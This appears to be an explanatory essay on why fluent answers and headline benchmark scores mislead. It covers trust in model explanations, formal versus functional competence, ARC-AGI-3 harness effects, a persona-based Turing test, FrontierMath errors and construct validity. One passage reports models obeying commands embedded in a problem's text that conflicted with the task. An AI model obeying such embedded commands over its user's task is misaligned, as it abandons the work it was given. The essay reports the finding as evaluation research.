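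### What wording does to a reader's judgement

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, most too hard for non-specialists, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the model's internal probability for each answer, which participants never saw.

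One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgement would score 1.

| Source of the rating | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its ordinary explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations gave participants little indication of which answers were right. Participants who thought they knew a topic did no better than the rest.

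In a second experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Participants' trust rose at each step up in length, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on the same measure with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference small enough to be noise.

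Participants paid attention to phrases such as "I am not sure". To simulate a model that hedged when it should, the researchers then selected the ratings in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's probability. People's judgements were noticeably better in that subset, so their errors were partly due to explanations whose wording did not reflect the model's probability.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but this is weaker evidence about fluency. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model probabilities, and the two models given the exam questions got only 50 to 55% of them right. Someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are mostly correct would have overestimated their accuracy here even if the prose had no effect. The finding about length avoids this problem because the same questions appeared with long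 and short explanations.

The experiment used models that are now old, and it measured trust in single answers rather than belief that a system is generally intelligent. But it shows that a system can look more reliable simply by producing more words. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it, that training may make this worse. Human raters tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so a model trained on those preferences will learn to produce them whether or not they are accurate. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, coined the word "epistemia" for the state in which a reader can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge, as he explains in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*.

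### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use language into two parts. Fluency is good evidence of one of them, formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. English speakers with formal competence know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", even though the singular "cabinet" is nearer the verb. They also accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days".

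Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on four abilities that are not specific to language:

- formal reasoning, such as logic and arithmetic
- knowledge of facts and common sense
- keeping track of who and what is where as a story or conversation goes on
- working out what other people think and intend

Knowing what a word means and how meanings combine in a sentence counts as formal competence, while general knowledge about the things words refer to counts as functional competence. *Large Language Models* (2023) compares this distinction to one that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller drew between linguistic form and the meaning outside it.

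The evidence that models have formal competence is strong. One standard test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on only about as much language as a child hears preferred the grammatical sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Models can also handle nonsense sentences, where they can't rely on knowing what words usually go together.

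Mahowald and colleagues found models' functional competence much less consistent than their formal competence. Models could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, so do the semantics. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits. Some models continued "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with a remark about the dog's colour.

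These failures are from 2024 or earlier, so they are not good evidence about current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. But the history shows why fluency is a poor measure of progress. GPT-2 was producing grammatical English in 2019, and formal competence has been close to its ceiling for several generations of models, while reasoning has improved enormously. Comparing GPT-4 and GPT-5 by their grammar would miss most of the difference between them.

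### Language and thought in the human brain

Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction on evidence that language and reasoning use different parts of the human brain. Some of it comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, where most people process language. The men had severe trouble with grammar but could still calculate, even when problems had brackets and the order of the steps mattered. In an earlier study, Varley and a colleague showed a familiar container with something unexpected inside to a man who had lost his grammar. He understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents.

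Brain imaging also suggests that language is separate from other kinds of thinking. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews experiments that first locate each person's language network. Researchers scan a volunteer reading sentences and then strings of nonsense words, find the areas that respond more to the sentences, and test whether those areas respond during other tasks. The language network is active when people listen, read, speak or write, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about someone's state of mind. Mathematics, logic and code engage a separate "multiple demand network", and reasoning about other minds engages another network. Mahowald and colleagues add that the multiple demand network handles reasoning even when the problem is given in words, as it is to a language model.

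Aphasia shows that people can think without much language, but refuting the fallacy that fluent language implies thought requires cases of fluency without the thought to match. Mahowald and colleagues point to semantic dementia, a disease in which people can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world. A patient may no longer know that pumpkins are orange, even when tested with pictures instead of words. This condition is much closer than aphasia to what critics suspect of language models.

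*Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* is a study of people with brain damage that reports a strong relationship between language and exact calculation. This would be hard to reconcile with a complete separation between the two. One explanation is that arithmetic consists of several abilities. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with aphasia who was very bad at recalling number facts but excellent at working out answers from facts they knew. Some kinds of calculation may therefore rely on language more than others.

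Cases of adults with brain damage also don't show whether those adults could have learned mathematics without language, as The Psychologist noted about the three men. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes this objection to Mahowald and colleagues, arguing that separate mechanisms in an adult do not show that language and thought developed separately. Mahowald and colleagues themselves report that children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people. Watumull, a more radical critic, argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and that communicating them is secondary. But the critics' best point is about how people develop the ability to think, and an adult who can calculate after losing grammar still shows that one ability can remain without the other.

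### Whether language is "AGI-complete" for a model

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who says that AGI arrived years ago, accepts that language is a distinct faculty in people but denies that the same is true of models. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word in any text, a model needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The words on the last page of a detective story, for instance, depend on who committed the crime. He adds that a model's linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated.

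Mahowald and colleagues concede that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text alone, because people put so much of what they know into words. The two sides disagree about how much of that competence a model actually learns by predicting text.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the separation inside five models. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they searched for a "circuit", a small set of connections that could produce most of the model's performance alone. They tested each circuit by replacing the signals everywhere else in the network with signals from a different input, and counted the circuit as sound if the model kept at least 85% of its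 performance.

They then compared the circuits in two ways. First, they counted the connections that two circuits shared as a fraction of all the connections in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task, so the formal tasks barely stood out as a group. Nothing in these models resembled the brain's single language network. Second, they ran one task's circuit on another task and scored the result from 0, for no success, to 1, for the full model's performance. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when the circuit and the task came from different groups. This is weak evidence of a division, since circuits mostly failed at other tasks of their own kind too.

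Agüera y Arcas is therefore right, at least for these models, that language and reasoning can't be cleanly separated. But the models seem to have many partly separate mechanisms for particular tasks, rather than one broad ability that comes with mastering language. Hanna and colleagues could study only fairly small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, that had only been pretrained. They expect further training to make little difference, but they did not test this.

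The argument depends more on what "masters language" means than on the internal layout. If it means producing grammatical, relevant text, then GPT-2 had largely done so by 2019 and could hardly reason, so language in this sense is not AGI-complete. If it means predicting everything people write, including proofs and the results of experiments, then mastery might well require general intelligence. But a fluent reply is no evidence of mastery in this second sense. Agüera y Arcas may be right about what full mastery would bring, but one would still have to test a model's reasoning to know whether it had achieved that mastery.

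The human evidence shows that a system can speak well and think badly, so fluency can't prove intelligence. But it doesn't follow that a fluent machine must think badly, because a network trained from scratch need not divide its work as a brain does.

Fluency is an even weaker guide to the abilities of models that developers went on to train on tasks with checkable answers. When the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, a failing program earns nothing, however elegant the explanation that comes with it, so this training directly targets functional competence. For legal advice or a letter of condolence, the reward often comes from people instead, who may like long, confident prose. The writing can be equally good in both cases, so the reader can't tell from it which kind of training produced the answer.

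### Reading one fluent answer

One exam question that Steyvers and colleagues used describes a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. It asks whether the carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum immediately afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but one version of its explanation gave a false reason, saying it was "sure" because "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions".

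The explanation is fluent, but its physics is wrong. Collisions conserve total momentum, while the velocity of each cart changes. The carts have the same velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who knew no mechanics would see a correct answer, a technical reason and a confident tone.

| Part of the answer | What it supports | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good grammar and the vocabulary of physics | Formal competence in English | An ability to work out what happens in a collision |
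| The correct choice | Very little, since a guess succeeds one time in four | Success on many unfamiliar questions |
| "Because" and a reason | An ability to write in the form of an explanation | Whether the reason is true and had any part in the choice |
| "I am sure" | An ability to follow instructions | The probability the model gave to the answer, and how often such answers are right |

The researchers recorded which option the model rated most likely before prompting it to explain that option, so the explanation played no part in the choice. The model said it was sure because they had told it to. When they told it to say it was not sure, it defended the same answer but expressed doubt about whether the carts were moving in the same direction. Many newer models write out their reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result, but a reader still has to check whether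 it did.

A better test would change the problem. Someone could ask how fast the joined carts move, which is three quarters of the first cart's original speed, or make the two carts equally heavy. With equally heavy carts, all four options are correct, and a model that can work through the mechanics should respond that the question no longer has a single answer.

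## Reading a headline benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and listed GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, at 7.8%. Both figures are genuine, but the two models ran in different harnesses, so the gap exaggerates how much the model itself improved. A reader who meets a score like this can check five things, in this order:

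1. who ran the test
2. which set of tasks they used
3. what harness and budget the system had
4. how the scoring rule turns results into a percentage
5. which people serve as the comparison

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

In François Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs all three tests, describes the design of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

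Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, inside and outside, and gravity. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, the first of which is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Roughly speaking, a system gets 100% if it completes every level in as few moves as people need.

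### Who ran the test, and on which games

ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public. It keeps 55 semi-private, for testing commercial models, and another 55 fully private, for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently. Scores on the public games mean little, because developers can study those games beforehand. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released software that completes all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

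A comparison that circulated in July 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI ran Sol itself, with altered settings, on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. In ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games could easily account for the gap between the two models' scores.

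Astra's scores don't have this problem. ARC Prize ran the model itself, on the semi-private games, in both of the harnesses it now uses.

### What the harness kept and what it threw away

At launch, ARC Prize tested every model with the same minimal harness and no tools, and told each one that it was playing a game and should try to win. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

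ARC Prize kept the harness bare because people who design custom harnesses can build their own understanding of the games into them. A harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which ranks custom harnesses, includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" that the foundation filled with as much human insight as possible. That harness's score of 95.3% on the public games is no evidence about any model's intelligence.

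OpenAI made a different complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models write private reasoning before they reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

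OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises older parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. These changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings that any customer could use, although he admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". He thought the differences were acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

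ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and uses compaction for long conversations. Astra's scores on the semi-private games were:

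| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and mentioned the changed settings only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares both models in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement for one new model. Sol's 38.3% can't be used as its Provider Adapter score because it comes from the easier public games.

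In the row for no reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points, even though the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction, or having more of the conversation available, may therefore explain much of the gain. This is a guess, because ARC Prize did not report runs with only one of the two settings turned on.

Astra's two scores are useful for different comparisons. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, while Astra in the Standard harness has only its written notes. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to win using only such notes.

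Budget can change a score as much as the harness does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A year later, ARC-AGI-2 had at least three different "top scores". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 24% for the best entry in the competition, which strictly limits computing. According to ARC Prize's review of the year, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a puzzle with a system built around Gemini 3 Pro. With Astra on ARC-AGI-3, however, the 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

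### How moves become a percentage

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline, h, by the number of actions the model took, a, and squares the result:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model can score at most 115% on a level, so that an accidental shortcut doesn't distort the total. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first three can get no more than 40% for the game (1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15). ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person.

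The percentage is therefore not the share of games won or levels completed. A model that won every game but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% at launch was still dismal. A model would get about that much by efficiently completing the first level in four of the 55 games and nothing else.

### Which people, and how they did

When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level on first sight. It left out games that fell short of this. Many games had six or more successful testers. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

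The baseline for actions is also stricter than "human level" suggests. ARC Prize tested about 500 people, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. For each level, it set the baseline at roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished, so the baseline describes a typical successful player rather than a typical participant.

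In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra beat that standard, using fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. "Human parity" is therefore a fair description of Astra's efficiency in these games, and the human comparison is more demanding than the headline implies.

### How earlier models lost and Astra won

A score doesn't show why a system failed, but ARC Prize also records every move. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding assistants compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

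The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never turned the container to the right angle before pouring.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, although the aim was to find the right combination of keys. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered.

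Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. The harness may be partly responsible, since OpenAI later found that it discarded reasoning, which makes it hard for a model to stick to a plan. ARC Prize also had to study GPT-5.5 in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself, because the ordinary runs did not include its reasoning.

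Astra's notes in the Standard harness show it doing what the earlier models had failed to do. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each instruction stands for a mechanism of a particular colour. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, meaning sets of explicit rules that a player can use to predict what an action will do.

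In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for the games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with its human tests, because the participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Why the foundation does not call it AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it kept that position when Astra got one. Its definition of AGI, which follows Chollet's, covers any skill a human can acquire. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules never change, chance plays no part and every level has a definite end, while real work often has none of these features. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

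Other results support his caution. OpenAI's announcement includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from a range of tests. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, both behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. A general improvement as large as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest should have raised this index by more than 0.3 points. But Astra also improved a great deal at some other tasks, including computer use.

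### A Turing test with a persona

The same five checks apply to a very different kind of result. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. (This is a different Bergen from the co-author of the *Nature* Comment.)

Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online volunteers, and they played 1,023 rounds. The researchers gave some models a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966.

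| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A judge who guessed would pick the program as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of rounds. The low scores for ELIZA and GPT-4o show that judges usually identified those two correctly, so they weren't simply guessing.

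The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. The prompt affected the score here as the harness did in ARC-AGI-3, so a headline that omits it credits the model with a gain that came from the researchers' choice of character. Whether the model passed also depends on the threshold. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would misidentify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 would have passed by that standard even without the persona.

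Passing the Turing test shows that a model with the right instructions can convincingly imitate a person in a short chat with someone who has no special training. This is an achievement, and it matters to anyone worried about fraud. But much of the conversation was small talk, which requires little reasoning or expert knowledge. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was judged to be the human 23% of the time, which suggests that five minutes of conversation is not a very demanding test. Longer conversations or expert judges might produce a different result.

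### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected, 43-problem version of the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can hide progress, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the test.

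Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and OpenAI rounded this up to 98% in the text of its announcement. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation and had access to many of its problems, as Epoch disclosed in January 2025, so a high score from OpenAI alone would be suspect. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87.8% on the corrected set, and even Opus 5 reached 73.2%. These figures come from OpenAI's table, and OpenAI had no reason to inflate a competitor's scores. The progress looks real, though like the Riemann proof, it is progress in mathematics specifically.

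Small score differences on such a short test are less reliable. TNW reports that OpenAI's announcement first gave Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Each problem is worth more than two percentage points, so the drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to about four problems.

### Low scores that did not last

People who doubt AGI claims can misread benchmarks too, usually by treating a low score as a permanent limit. The best general-purpose models went from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, but o3 reached 75.7% before the end of that year. Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 about nine months after the best commercial model scored 37.6%.

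Model scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in less than six months. Models scored under 1% in March 2026, Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra's lower score in September was 62.7%. ARC Prize, which built the test, found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that a model able to win the games would still need many more moves than a person.

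Other companies soon followed. By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't label the harness used for each score, so their order means little. With all three above 97%, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models.

ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models from many others. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Success at the puzzles in the first two tests evidently does not guarantee success at the games in the third, although the same designers made all three to measure how well a system handles novelty. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. If the leading models do badly on such a test at first,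 they may soon improve, as they did on the earlier ones.

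## Checking that a test measures the ability it names

The leading models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. But a score can be honest, and come from a well-documented harness, without showing that a model has the ability the test is named for. Someone can pass the written part of a driving test and still be unable to steer. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it does. Researchers can check it in several ways:

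1. change the surface of a task while keeping its logic
2. ask for the rule behind an answer as well as the answer
3. raise the difficulty step by step and see where performance breaks down
4. try the ability in real work

### Why an exam that works for people may fail for models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and whenever they write one.

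In their notation, an interpretation f is a way of sorting every possible statement or example of a concept into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

In other words, no person can answer all the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. A model might answer every question correctly and still interpret the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Their framework doesn't show that exams are bad tests of models, because that depends on how models actually misunderstand concepts.

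### Contamination and shortcuts

A model can pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure if the test items, or close variants of them, were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out because developers train models on much of the internet, where researchers publish their tests.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how contamination complicated research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In the classic test, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone else moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. GPT-4 matched people on a collection of published tests like this one, but its training data probably included many of them. On a new set written by other researchers, it scored about 10 percentage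 points below people. On 40 new stories written by an assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study, it did about as well as six-year-olds. Contamination may have inflated the first result, but it can't account for all of GPT-4's success.

A shortcut is a pattern that happens to give the right answer without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a grid puzzle where the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Models receive the colours as numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, although it ignores where the colours are in the row.

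New test items expose memorised answers, but a shortcut can still work on them if testers build them the same way as the old ones.

### Changing the surface and keeping the logic

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that became a popular test of reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Every version of a problem takes the same steps to solve, so a model that works through those steps should do about equally well on all of them.

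Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on math word problems and on new versions of them with changed names and numbers. Accuracy varied from one set of versions to the next, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's small Gemma2-9B. Most models did better on the original problems than on typical new versions, which suggested that the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In one such problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days and five of them are a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five from the total. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

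This conclusion is weaker than it looked where it depends on changed names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a statistical method that doesn't count 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight showed a statistically significant change between the original problems and the new versions.

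The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. To see how much this mattered, Długosz and colleagues calculated each problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. A problem containing 8, 20 and 300 has a load of 0.9 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.7. When they accounted for this load, the result was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those models may have had more trouble with long sums than with logic.

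A change that isn't statistically significant could still be real, and 100 underlying problems may be too few to detect a small change. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most dramatic failures, and studied only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems at up to five levels of severity to make 4,473 tests. The four models were again not the newest, and the strongest was OpenAI's o4-mini. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and odd formatting well. But all four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. They also failed when the text included commands that conflicted with the task. The second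 result is harder to interpret, because a model that obeys a command to ignore the question may still be able to do the arithmetic.

In a letter-string analogy, the solver learns that "abc" changes to "abd" and has to say what "ijk" changes to. An early study found that GPT-3 matched people at these problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used alphabets in an unfamiliar order, and people coped with the change much better than GPT models did. The original team replied that the models were bad at counting positions in a list. When the team let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it could solve the altered problems, so the earlier failures may have come from poor counting rather than an inability to reason by analogy.

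A change to a theory-of-mind test led to the same kind of dispute. In the original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that she would now know what was in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when another team spelled out what such changes imply, for example that someone looking at a transparent bag can see the contents. GPT-3.5 had failed to apply common knowledge about transparent bags, which is a different problem from being unable to represent beliefs.

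In the newest study of this kind, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models, including some from 2026, on grid puzzles. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts in ConceptARC, a public puzzle set covering ideas such as "inside and outside" and "count". Eight models that anyone can download averaged 54.39% on the public puzzles and 31.18% on 1,600 new ones. Contamination may explain part of the difference, since the public set dates from 2023, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the new counting puzzles require the solver to paint the count as stripes over the original grid instead of drawing separate bars.

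Mondorf and colleagues gave each new puzzle ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. It solved 63.48% of individual grids. If it had solved each grid independently at that rate, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly correct one for many others, which a test with one grid per puzzle could not have shown.

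### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to ask how the solver got the answer. Beger and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a rule in plain words along with each finished grid. They compared the rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study. They then classed each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit.

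When it could run code, o3 got 75.6% of grids correct, slightly more than the 73% people got. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The models' rules tended to refer to cells, rows and numerical values, while people wrote about shapes and objects.

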